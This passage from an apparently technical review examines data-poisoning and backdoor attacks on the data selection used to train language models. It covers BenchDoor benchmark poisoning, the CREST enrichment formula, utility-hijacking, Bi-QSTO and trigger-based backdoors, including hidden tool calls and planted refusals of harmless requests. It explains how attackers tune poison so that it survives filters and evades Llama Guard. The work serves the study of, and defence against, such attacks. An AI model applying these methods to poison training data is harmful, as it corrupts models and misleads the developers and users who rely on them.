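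For now, Infusion is a minor threat to language models. Rosser and colleagues conclude that it mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has. They say it gets harder with larger language models, partly because influence estimates are less accurate and because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel. They suggest that the edited documents could get past filters for strange or toxic text, since the documents need not resemble the payload, but they did not test this.

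### Shaping the target examples

So far the attackers have changed the data or the model, but influence also depends on the target examples. In the earlier worked example, the mislabelled training example had a gradient of (−6, 8) and ranked last of the four for a target with gradient (1, 0). If the target's gradient were (0, 1) instead, the mislabelled example would have a dot product of 8 with it and rank first.

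*Small edits, large models* (2026) studied a real case, measuring the influence of 236 documents, about half of them Wikipedia articles edited by animal advocates. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all edited articles in each of five training runs. For general questions about the same subjects, about half of the top ten were edited articles, as expected by chance.

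Developers often use benchmark questions as targets, and many benchmarks are public, so an attacker can study the targets even if they can't change them. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that influence methods often favour training examples that share words with the target, whether or not they share its meaning. Copying a benchmark's vocabulary might therefore be enough to raise a poisoned example's score. This wouldn't always work, since LESS matched a Bengali question with English examples of the same task.

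An attacker who writes some of the benchmark has a more direct way to make poisoned examples look influential. LESS scores each example only by its best match across the benchmark's subjects, so someone who wrote the questions for one of 57 subjects might get examples selected that are useless for the other 56. There seems to be no published test of this.

### BenchDoor

The closest experiments concern benchmarks as a reason to adopt a dataset. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that developers look for data that raises their benchmark scores. An attacker can offer a backdoored dataset that raises these scores, or poison the benchmark itself and wait for developers to train on it.

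The experiments covered three tasks. On MMLU (5% poisoning rate), the backdoored model chose the first answer whenever the options had a certain format. When classifying the sentiment of tweets (10%), it labelled any tweet about AI as negative. The third task, FalseReject (2%), checks whether models needlessly refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics, and the payload was to refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses.

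Wu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in five scenarios, for 30 combinations in total. The table gives the range of results across the tasks and models:

| What the developer trains on | Benchmark gain (percentage points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data, with a clean benchmark | 2–37 | 92–100% |
| Poisoned test questions | 19–53 | 87–100% |
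| Paraphrases of poisoned test questions | 19–43 | 94–100% |
| Paraphrases, after removing near-copies | 17–42 | 90–100% |
| Poisoned training data, with a benchmark the attacker also controls | 15–47 | 82–100% |

In the last scenario, the attacker placed the same cue in the training data and the benchmark. On MMLU and the tweets, the wording of the instructions revealed the correct answer. Models learned this shortcut and scored above 99%, as did most models trained directly on test questions. A careful developer should find such scores suspicious. The clean-benchmark scenario is more worrying because nothing about the evaluation is wrong, and the gains on MMLU were a believable 2 to 4 points.

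These gains don't mean that the poison was useful, because Wu and colleagues compared each model with one that had not trained on the new data, most of which was clean. When the benchmark was clean, adding more poison made the gain smaller. The poisoned examples benefited from being in the same dataset as good ones. This would help an attacker if the developer accepts or rejects whole datasets, but much less if a selector scores each example separately.

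Paraphrasing destroyed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters, but triggers based on a topic or on the format of the options almost always survived. The number of poisoned examples needed also varied. With a poisoned tweet dataset and a clean benchmark, 100 poisoned examples produced 99% attack success. When the developer trained on poisoned test tweets or paraphrases of them, attack success was below 8% even with 200. Each result comes from a single training run.

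The researchers also tried two removal filters, one for inputs with high perplexity and one for examples with a high loss after training. When set to delete at most 5% of the clean data, the perplexity filter removed 2.8% of the poison in MMLU and none in the other two tasks. The poisoned inputs were easier to predict than clean ones, and after training the poisoned answers had lower losses too. A selector that keeps difficult examples might therefore have discarded much of this poison, if it used a model already trained on the data.

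The attack was much weaker with preference training. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO dataset so that the chosen answers expressed a negative view of AI. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 1% to 7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Benchmark scores for helpfulness rose by 1 point for the Pythia model and 18 points for the Qwen model.

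Both models had learned the poisoned preferences. After training, they gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one on about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. But DPO only compares the two answers in a pair. If the chosen answer has a probability of one in a million and the rejected one has one in a billion, the model strongly prefers the chosen answer but will almost never write it.

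BenchDoor did not test influence-based selection. The developer trained on all the data supplied, or on paraphrases of it, and no selector ranked the examples by their effect on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues studied only the incentive to adopt a dataset, which they approximated with benchmark gains. They acknowledge that real developers also consider factors such as cost and the supplier's reputation.

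Influence-based selection could make a poisoned benchmark more dangerous. If some target questions contain the trigger and have the attacker's answer marked as correct, their gradients point towards learning the backdoor. The selector would then favor training examples that teach it, and poisoned examples with the same trigger and answer should rank near the top. With a clean benchmark, the attacker would have to make the poison resemble useful training data for ordinary questions, which is probably much harder.

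## When does a filter concentrate poison instead of removing it?

Ren and colleagues give an exact formula for how much a selector concentrates poison, which they call CREST (Compatibility-driven Rank Enrichment in Selector Tails). The derivation requires only simple counting.

### The formula

Take a pool of N examples with a poisoning rate of r, and a selector with a budget of b. Let S_p be the survival rate of the poisoned examples and S_c that of the clean ones. The selector keeps rN × S_p poisoned examples and (1 − r)N × S_c clean ones, which together fill the bN available places. Dividing by N gives:

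b = r S_p + (1 − r) S_c

The poisoning rate after selection is r S_p / b. Enrichment, E, is that rate divided by the original rate r:

E = S_p / b

In the first equation, b is a weighted average of the two survival rates, so the selector concentrates poison (E > 1) exactly when S_p > S_c.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and keeps 1,500. If 910 of the poisoned examples survive, the poison's survival rate S_p is 0.91 and the enrichment E is 0.91 / 0.15, or 6.07. Only 590 of the 9,000 clean examples (6.6%) survive. Filtering therefore raises the share of poison from 10% of the pool to 61% of the training data. Ren and colleagues measured an enrichment of 6.07 when they wrote refusals to suit IFD.

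Dividing one survival rate by the other gives a good estimate of E only when poison makes up a small part of the selected data. Here it would give an inaccurate 13.9. At the poisoning rates of 9 to 10% in most of Ren and colleagues' experiments, the estimate was off by a median of 22%.

S_p can't be more than 1, so E can't be more than 1/b. With a budget of 15%, the maximum is 6.67. The quality selector DEITA reached this maximum on insecure code by keeping all 93 poisoned examples from a pool of 1,488, which raised the poisoning rate from 6% to 42%. Because the maximum depends on the budget, enrichment figures from different budgets are hard to compare. An E of 7.04 with a 5% budget means that only 35% of the poison survived, while a lower E of 6.07 with a 15% budget means that 91% survived.

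The cap also lets developers calculate a limit without knowing which examples are poisoned. If a filter keeps a fraction b of the pool, someone who supplies a fraction r of the pool can supply at most r/b of the training data. A supplier of 1% of the pool could supply up to 6.7% of the training data if the filter keeps 15% of the pool, and up to 20% if it keeps 5%.

### Only the highest scores matter

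Poison can have a lower average score than clean data and still become more concentrated after filtering. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 poisoned examples score 90 and the other 500 score 10, for an average of 50, while the 9,000 clean examples score between 40 and 80 and average 60. A selector that keeps the 1,500 highest-scoring examples keeps the 500 poisoned examples that scored 90 and 1,000 clean ones. E is 0.5 / 0.15, or 3.3, and a third of the resulting training data is poison.

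A different budget can reverse the result. If the developer keeps 5,000 of these examples, the same 500 poisoned ones survive and E is exactly 1. If the developer keeps 9,000, E falls to 0.56, so the selector removes a larger share of the poison than of the clean data. At that budget, the selector works much like a removal filter that deletes the worst tenth of the pool.

Ren and colleagues varied the budget for three combinations of selector and payload with high enrichment. Between 10% and 40%, E fell as the budget grew. A larger budget lowers the cutoff, and E falls when the newly admitted examples contain a smaller share of poison than those already selected. Between 2% and 10%, E sometimes rose slightly as the budget grew. This could happen if a few clean examples scored highest and most of the poison scored just below them.

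They also varied the poisoning rate, using false facts as the payload, IFD as the selector and a budget of 5%. The last two columns below follow from the formula:

| Poisoning rate before selection | Enrichment | Poison that survived | Poisoning rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.04 | 35% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.78 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 12.81 | 64% | 6% |

Enrichment is higher at low poisoning rates because poisoned examples compete with one another for places in the selected data. A supplier who contributes few poisoned examples therefore gets a larger fraction of them selected than one who contributes many, but they still make up a smaller share of the training data.

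### Checking a selector before training

To find out which selectors are vulnerable to which payloads, Ren and colleagues used a *tail statistic*. They rank the clean examples alone, find the score that would admit the top 15%, and measure what fraction of the poison scores above it. The results for six combinations were:

| Payload | Selector | Tail statistic | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | IFD | 0.624 | 3.63 |
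| False facts | DEITA | 0.596 | 3.59 |
| False facts | LESS | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0 | 0.17 |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 1.000 | 6.67 |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | 0 |

The vulnerable combinations all scored at least 0.596 and the others at most 0.008. A selector can be vulnerable to one payload and not another, as IFD was here.

AlpaGasus let a little poison through despite a tail statistic of 0 because its actual cutoff was slightly lower than the one in the test. With 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones, the test's cutoff is based on the top 15% of the clean data, which is 750 examples, but the developer keeps 15% of the whole pool, which is 825. If hardly any poison ranks above the test's cutoff, the selector fills the remaining places with lower-ranked examples, a few of which are poisoned.

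The tail statistic is nearly the same as S_p, measured with a slightly different cutoff, so it was bound to agree with enrichment. The wide gap between the two groups mainly means that none of these six combinations fell in the middle, though other combinations might.

The test is still useful because it needs only a scoring pass, not a training run. Its main limitation is that someone must know which examples are poisoned. Developers could write their own examples of a payload they worry about and see how the selector ranks them. However, a low result would apply only to those examples, and an attacker who tuned poisoned examples to the selector might do much better.

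### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Selection can raise poison's share of the training data but can't increase the number of poisoned examples. In the first example, the number fell from 1,000 to 910 while the share rose from 10% to 61%. The selector helped slightly if the harm depends on the number, but if it depends on the share, the developer would have been much safer training on the whole pool.

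The best evidence for the figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

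The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the formulas they fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly increases as the dataset gets larger.

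The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. Lowering it in the same German experiment with 1,000 examples raised the number from 20 to 90. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". More complicated payloads may need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to test a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

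For backdoors like these, a developer should care about the survival rate and can mostly ignore enrichment. If a backdoor needs 100 poisoned examples in training, the attacker must submit 5,000 when 2% survive selection, but only about 110 when 91% survive, which is little more than they would need without a selector.

### Why a trigger makes the difference

A payload without a trigger has to compete with clean examples that teach the opposite. Suppose a fraction p of the training answers to ordinary requests are refusals, and the model refuses with probability q. Ignoring the exact wording of the answers, its average loss is:

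loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p. A model that fitted this data perfectly would refuse 10% of requests when 10% of the answers were refusals, and 61% when 61% were. If the model always gave its most likely answer, it would switch from never refusing to always refusing once refusals passed half of the answers. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with IFD, more than half of the selected data was poison, and the model refused 94% of harmless test requests.

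A trigger mostly removes this competition. If only the poisoned examples contain the trigger, p is 1 for prompts that contain it, however much clean data the developer adds. The model just needs enough of these examples to learn what the trigger means. This fits a theoretical result in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) that the best trigger moves inputs in the direction where clean data thins out fastest.

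The relevant share is therefore poison's share of the examples with similar prompts, not of the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests included one clean refusal for every poisoned example, in which the model complied with a harmful request after a trigger. The extra clean data consisted of harmless requests, so poison always made up half of the examples about harmful ones. These experiments show that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but they don't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

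### Evidence that share matters

Li and colleagues studied poisoned data meant to make a model less safe in general, without a trigger. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones and used a quality selector to discard 90% of the data. Between 91 and 92 poisoned examples survived, which raised the poisoned share from 5% to nearly half. A language model then rated the trained models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

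Fine-tuning on clean data also weakens safety somewhat, and it did less damage when the dataset was smaller. The fairest measure of the poison's effect is therefore the difference from a model that trained on clean data at the same budget:

| Model | Added harm without selection | Added harm after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.20 | 2.28 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.22 | 1.74 |

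The poison did more harm in all three models, even though there was slightly less of it. Li and colleagues reduced the harm by adding more clean data to the mixture, but the benefit levelled off.

Ren and colleagues' results with false facts support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Training on all 5,500 examples, 500 of them poisoned, lowered a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 3.4 percentage points. Training on a selected 825, only 200 of them poisoned, lowered it by 6.2 points. The 3.4-point drop was not statistically significant, and both drops are averages of three runs.

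They also replaced the 200 poisoned examples the selector chose with 200 picked at random from the same 500. In a single run of each, the score fell by 5.5 points both times, so the selector probably did damage by changing the proportions, not by finding the most harmful examples.

The effects of other payloads without triggers also seem to depend on the poisoned share of the training data. Draganov and colleagues found this for Phantom Transfer's hidden preferences. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text used to pretrain language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate.

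Training on narrow bad behaviour, such as wrong medical advice, can also make a model misbehave much more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this appeared only when the share of incorrect examples in a 6,000-example dataset reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%. Because the dataset's size was fixed, the number and share of incorrect examples rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour generally rose with the share of insecure code, but on some test questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined.

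### When removing clean data weakens a backdoor

Concentrating poison can work against the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, trained on only these lists, never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

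With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest, at 59%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and it disappeared when all the data was poisoned. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model can't learn from them alone whether German goes with the name or the task. Adding clean lists, which have the task without the name, lets it learn that German goes with the name.

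Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a simple regression model. For clean examples of the same kind as the poison, the fraction of the hidden behaviour that the trained model picks up is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are constants, which they set to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. L is 0.38 for the 1,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean examples from the start of this section, and 0.20 for the 910 and 590 left after selection. The selector would have nearly halved the strength of the backdoor while raising the poisoned share of the data from 10% to about 61%.

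This probably applies to only some backdoors, because many work without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with old-fashioned bird names and with mislabelled digits, but the clean examples usually had to resemble the poisoned ones closely. In the German experiment, adding only general instruction data did nothing. The language models they tested were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

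Clean data also helps an attacker by keeping a backdoor hidden. In the tool-call experiments, *SilentCall* reports that the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A selector that kept 910 poisoned examples and 590 clean ones could therefore produce a model that misbehaves without its trigger, and ordinary testing would be much more likely to catch that misbehavior.

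## What happened when instruction data was written to suit a filter?

In October 2026, two groups tested whether an attacker can write instruction data that a selector is more likely to keep and that still harms the trained model. Ren and colleagues tried their attack, *utility-hijacking*, on several kinds of selector. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed their attack, Bi-QSTO, at selectors that rate quality. Both attacks worked very well in some settings and hardly at all in others.

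### Submitting the best of several versions

In utility-hijacking, the attacker chooses a payload and has a language model write several versions of each poisoned example, all containing that payload. The attacker scores the versions with a copy of the selector or a surrogate, and submits the highest-scoring one. For refusals, Ren and colleagues also tested unadapted poison, which has the same payload but isn't chosen from several versions.

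They used three payloads: refusing harmless requests, stating false facts, and writing code with any of three common security weaknesses. The six selectors were IFD, LESS, DEITA, AlpaGasus, BIDS (which uses influence scores but is designed to balance several skills) and InsTag (which uses the variety of topic tags attached to the data). Most of the clean data came from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Poison made up 9 to 10% of the pool, and the budget was 15%. The trained models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

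The researchers did not test every combination. These are the main results:

| Payload | Selector | Enrichment, unadapted | Enrichment, adapted | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | IFD | 1.21 | 6.07 | Refused 94% of harmless requests, up from 0% |
| Refusals | LESS | 1.85 | 5.18 | Refused 19% |
| Refusals | DEITA | 0.27 | 0.93 | Refused 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | not tested | 3.64 | TruthfulQA score fell 7.2 points |
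| False facts | AlpaGasus | not tested | 0.20 | TruthfulQA score fell 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | not tested | 6.67 | 57% of outputs insecure, up from 0% |
| Insecure code | IFD | not tested | 0 | No model trained |

The code results come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the others from a 7-billion-parameter one. LESS gave similar figures with Llama 3 8B, where adapting the refusals raised enrichment from 1.93 to 5.67.

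Writing several versions of a refusal helps so much because only one has to survive the filter. With a budget of 15%, an enrichment of 1.21 means that 18% of the unadapted refusals survived IFD. If an attacker wrote ten versions of a refusal and each had an independent 18% chance of surviving, at least one would survive with probability 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. In the experiment, 91% of the adapted refusals survived.

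Under DEITA, about 4% of the unadapted refusals survived. The same calculation predicts that 34% would survive after adaptation, but only 14% did. The calculation is rough, partly because the cutoff rises as more poison scores well. Still, the gap suggests that DEITA gives nearly every version of a refusal a low score, so writing more versions doesn't help much.

### How much harm did the selected poison do?

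To check whether the selector, LESS, was responsible for the refusals, Ren and colleagues replaced it with random selection of the same number of examples from the same poisoned dataset. Enrichment fell from 5.18 to 1.11, and the trained model refused 1% of harmless requests instead of 19%.

IFD led to 94% refusals and LESS to only 19%, although their enrichment figures were fairly close. At the poisoning rates in these experiments, poison made up 55 to 61% of the data that IFD selected and 47 to 52% of the data that LESS selected. This small difference could have a large effect, because refusals can dominate a model's responses once they make up more than half of its training data. The refusals were also worded differently, because the attacker adapted them to each selector.

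MMLU scores hardly changed, falling from 73.2 to 73.0 with IFD, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the refusals. But the model refused 94% of harmless requests, which anyone chatting with it would notice within minutes. A simple filter might also have removed much of this poison before selection. Li and colleagues used one to prepare their own clean data, following earlier work in deleting refusals by searching for typical phrases.

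The insecure code is more worrying because a user could easily miss it. In three training runs, the poisoned models wrote insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test outputs, while the clean models never did. Scores on the programming test HumanEval stayed about the same. The researchers trained these models on selections from an earlier, larger version of the pool, so the enrichment of 6.67 and the 57% rate of insecure code don't come from exactly the same training data.

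The evidence on false facts is less dramatic. Across the six selectors, higher enrichment tended to go with a larger loss of truthfulness (rank correlations of −0.77 and −0.89 on two measures), but six selectors are too few to establish a trend. The 6.2-point drop in TruthfulQA score described earlier was for the 32-billion-parameter model (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.9).

The random-selection control for false facts was a narrower test than the one for refusals, because it kept the number of poisoned examples the same. The multiple-choice score fell equally for selected and randomly chosen falsehoods. When the model wrote its own answers, the share of true ones fell by 3.8 percentage points with the selected falsehoods and 4.8 with the random ones, so neither result suggests that IFD picked out especially harmful falsehoods.

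An attacker who supplies only a small part of the pool may gain little from these payloads. In the test with 1% poison, the filter raised the false facts' share 10.78-fold, but they still made up only 11% of the selected data. Ren and colleagues trained no models in that test. When they trained on other data with about 10% poison, refusals rose to just 1%, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was not statistically significant. An attacker with 1% of the pool would probably need a backdoor, and none of the three payloads had a trigger.

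### Why did each selector miss different payloads?

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the score and the payload conflict strongly when the score measures something the payload damages, and weakly otherwise.

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trained DEITA's two public scoring models by having ChatGPT improve examples step by step and then rank the versions. ChatGPT improved the answers mainly in helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail. A refusal does badly on nearly all of these, and an attacker can't make it helpful without removing the payload. A detailed answer containing a false fact, or a complete program with a security hole, can do well on all of them.

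The selector in *AlpaGasus* (2023) uses a language model to grade each example from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of grading as a rating of the answer's accuracy, which would explain why so few false facts survived. This would protect a developer only as far as the grader can detect false claims, and one about an obscure subject might still get a good grade.

IFD is high when the instruction does little to help predict the answer. A refusal needs few details from the request, which may be why refusals score high. A precise description of a program makes the code that follows much easier to predict, which may be why the filter kept none of the insecure code. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them directly.

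Refusals are not especially hard for a model to predict. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that uses refusals to make a model biased. When the paper tested a loss filter against this attack, deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than deleting at random. The paper suggests that refusals are easy for safety-trained models to learn because these models can already refuse. This is consistent with the enrichment of only 1.21 for unadapted refusals under IFD, where the attacker gained mainly by choosing between versions.

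A developer therefore can't rely on one safe selector, since DEITA slightly diluted refusals but concentrated insecure code, while IFD did the reverse.

### Does quality selection remove ordinary harmful data?

Li and colleagues ran two sets of openly harmful examples, which had not been adapted to pass a filter, through five quality selectors. Most of the selectors removed these examples faster than they removed the clean data.

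An exception was a version of IFD from *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that scores data with the small model GPT-2. On one of the two sets, it discarded a larger proportion of the clean data than of the harmful data, so the harmful share rose. Selection can therefore increase the share of poisoned data even when the attacker has not tried to suit the filter.

The main experiments used DataMan to select training data from the mixture of 100 poisoned and 1,900 clean examples described earlier. The clean examples came from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers. The researchers discarded between 0% and 90% of the mixture before training.

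DataMan was good at finding openly harmful examples. Discarding the lowest-rated 10% of the mixture removed 70 of the 100, and discarding 30% removed 94. But the 30 left by the lighter filter were still enough to make Llama 2 much more harmful. Its answers to 330 harmful requests averaged 3.92 on the 1-to-5 harm scale, compared with 2.33 after training on clean data at the same budget.

### Poison written for quality raters

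Bi-QSTO is designed to produce examples that have a high quality rating and a gradient like that of openly harmful data. Li and colleagues measure this similarity by averaging the gradients of a set of harmful examples and computing the cosine similarity between that average and the new example's gradient. The calculation is much like the one in LESS, except that the targets here are examples of behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

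*Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives some independent evidence that ordinary-looking text can have such a gradient. It describes a filter that uses gradients to find ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training, and reports that the gradients of insecure code can resemble those of unrelated harmful behaviour. The property that Bi-QSTO is meant to give its examples might therefore also help a developer detect them.

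The researchers made two sets of poison, one starting from openly harmful examples and one from ordinary Dolly examples. They compared these with two older methods, Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N, which write nothing new but search Dolly for harmless examples that happen to weaken safety. The table shows the results after the selector had discarded 90% of the data:

| Poison | Survival rate | Harm score, Llama 2 7B | Harm score, Llama 3 8B | Harm score, Qwen2 7B |
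|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data only) | – | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Openly harmful | 0% | 1.87 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Bi-Anchor | 32% | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Self-Inf-N | 12–39% | 2.05 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Bi-QSTO, from ordinary examples | 83–85% | 2.20 | 2.36 | 1.63 |
| Bi-QSTO, from harmful examples | 91–92% | 3.30 | 4.01 | 3.43 |

The second row shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance. None of the openly harmful examples survived the filter, so those models trained only on clean data, yet Llama 2 scored 1.87 instead of 1.65. A difference of about 0.2 is therefore not good evidence that a poison worked. By that standard, the poison made from harmful examples clearly worked on all three models, while the older methods did little or nothing.

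Most of the version made from ordinary examples survived filtering, but it had only a moderate effect on the two Llama models and none on Qwen2. In some of the Llama 2 answers that Li and colleagues print, the model no longer refuses, but it replies in one or two words that give almost no usable information. Many of the poisoned examples also had very short answers, so the model may have learned to answer briefly and directly. *Follow the Gradient* lists direct responses among the possible sources of harm in ordinary-looking data.

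A content filter such as Llama Guard, a model that checks text for unsafe content, would also have missed most of the poison made from harmful examples. Llama Guard flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 after the researchers had turned harmful examples into Bi-QSTO poison.

The harm scores depend on which language model judges the answers. Five models rated the same 330 answers, and their average scores ranged from 3.17 to 3.58. All the scores in the table come from one judge, so they can be compared with each other but shouldn't be compared with scores from other studies.

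### Harm from clean data

Without data selection, clean data accounted for about four fifths of the increase in Llama 2's harm score. The score was 1.13 before fine-tuning, 2.25 after training on clean data alone, and 2.55 when Bi-QSTO poison was added.

*DataShield* (2026) examined why harmless fine-tuning has this effect. The fine-tuned models' internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models had become more likely to comply. Training on examples in which the model always helps could plausibly cause this shift, even if no example is harmful.

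Selection lowered Llama 2's harm score when all the data was clean and raised it when the pool contained Bi-QSTO poison. A developer who tested the selector only on clean data would have concluded that it made the model safer.

### What does a high rating cost the attacker?

Li and colleagues measured the conflict between payload and score by removing parts of their method. One version dropped the quality requirement. Another imposed it from the start, without first looking for harmful gradients alone. These are the harm scores for Llama 2:

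| Poison | Trained on poison alone | Mixed with clean data, no selection | Mixed, 90% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 4.46 | 4.42 | 1.87 |
| Bi-QSTO without the quality requirement | 4.30 | 3.01 | 3.21 |
| Full Bi-QSTO | 3.58 | 2.55 | 3.30 |
| Bi-QSTO with the quality requirement from the start | 3.15 | 2.54 | 2.64 |

The loss of strength is clearest in the first column, where openly harmful examples were the strongest poison and the poison became weaker as the researchers put more emphasis on quality. One likely reason is that explicit content contributes to an example's harmfulness but also leads quality raters to mark it down.

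Judging by the last column, the quality requirement in Bi-QSTO (Bi-Stage Quality-Constrained Safety-Degradation Text Optimization) seems less important than the attack's name suggests. The requirement raised the share of examples with the top rating from 42% to 91%, but raised the harm score after selection by only 0.09, well within the variation between models trained on clean data. Even without the requirement, 88% of the examples had one of the top two ratings, so the rewritten text was apparently already good enough for this selector, at least with these examples.

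An attacker facing a mild filter would do better with openly harmful examples than with Bi-QSTO. When the selector discarded only 10% of the data, openly harmful examples scored 3.92, 4.28 and 3.88 on the three models, while Bi-QSTO scored 2.45, 3.71 and 3.14. Bi-QSTO did better when the selector discarded 30% or more. This comparison leaves out content filters, which would have caught most of the openly harmful examples.

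Li and colleagues also prove a simple limit on quality selection. Suppose an attacker can turn any ordinary example into a poisoned one while changing its quality score by at most δ. Then, for any cutoff τ:

share of poisoned examples scoring at least τ ≥ share of ordinary examples scoring at least τ + δ

For instance, if 20% of ordinary examples score at least 85 out of 100 and δ is 5, at least 20% of the poisoned examples score 80 or more. A developer could remove those only by raising the cutoff, which would also remove good data. The proof assumes that the attacker can keep δ small without losing the payload. That is the difficult part, and attackers seem unable to do it for refusals under DEITA.

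Resemblance to a harmful gradient is also only an estimate of an example's effect. Maximizing it may not produce the most harmful training set, just as Muhamed and colleagues didn't get the strongest backdoors from the highest influence scores.

### Why did surrogates work this time?

ALA, the attack on active learning, failed when the attacker didn't have the developer's model. The attacks on instruction data depended much less on having that model.

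Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who used an 8-billion-parameter model to adapt false facts to the filter, while the developer computed instruction-following difficulty (IFD) with a 32-billion-parameter model. Both models were from the Qwen3 family. When the filter kept 5% of the data, about 35% of the poison survived, an enrichment of 7.07. The researchers measured only which examples were selected and did not train a model on them.

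Using a larger scoring model made the filter favor the false facts more strongly. With the pool held fixed, their enrichment rose from 2.84 to 5.12 and then 7.04 as the researchers used larger Qwen3 models to compute IFD. A possible reason is that larger models have learned more facts. A model that has learned the right answer to a question assigns a lower probability to a false answer given that question, which raises IFD.

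IFD also ranks ordinary data similarly across models. In *Superfiltering*, rankings from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, correlated at 0.68 to 0.80 with those from Llama 2 7B on three datasets, where 1 would mean identical order. The models agreed less on which examples scored highest. On the dataset that Ren and colleagues later used, the two models had about half of their top 15% in common and only 24% of their top 5%, where chance would give 15% and 5%. A small surrogate should therefore help an attacker find versions that score highly, but it should help less when the developer keeps only a tiny share of the data.

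Poison that Bi-QSTO made with Llama 2 7B also worked on other models. After 90% filtering, the harm score was 4.05 for Llama 3 8B and 2.85 for Qwen2 7B, well above their scores of about 1.7 with clean data. It was 3.92 for Llama 2 13B and 2.93 for Llama 2 70B. For these two larger models, Li and colleagues give only the scores before any fine-tuning, about 1.1, as a baseline. That comparison is less informative because fine-tuning on clean data would probably have raised those scores too.

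Second, poison written for DataMan also survived better than the other kinds of poison under DEITA and QuRater, another model that rates text quality. These selectors were all trained on language models' ratings of writing quality, so it isn't surprising that they rate some of the same examples highly. The result doesn't show that the poison would survive a different kind of selector, such as IFD or LESS.

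Uncertainty scores seem to depend much more on the model. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) found that when one model chose training data by its own uncertainty, a different model often learned less from that data than from a random sample. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that such data helped a second model in some cases but not others, and linked this to how much the two models' choices of examples differed. Neither study involved an attacker, so ALA's method alone does not explain the disagreement between models.

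Like the backdoor built from high-variance prompts, utility-hijacking chooses between complete pieces of text. This may help it transfer to other models better than ALA, which makes many small changes to each image. But this can't be the full explanation, because Bi-QSTO used one model's gradients to guide its changes and still worked on others.

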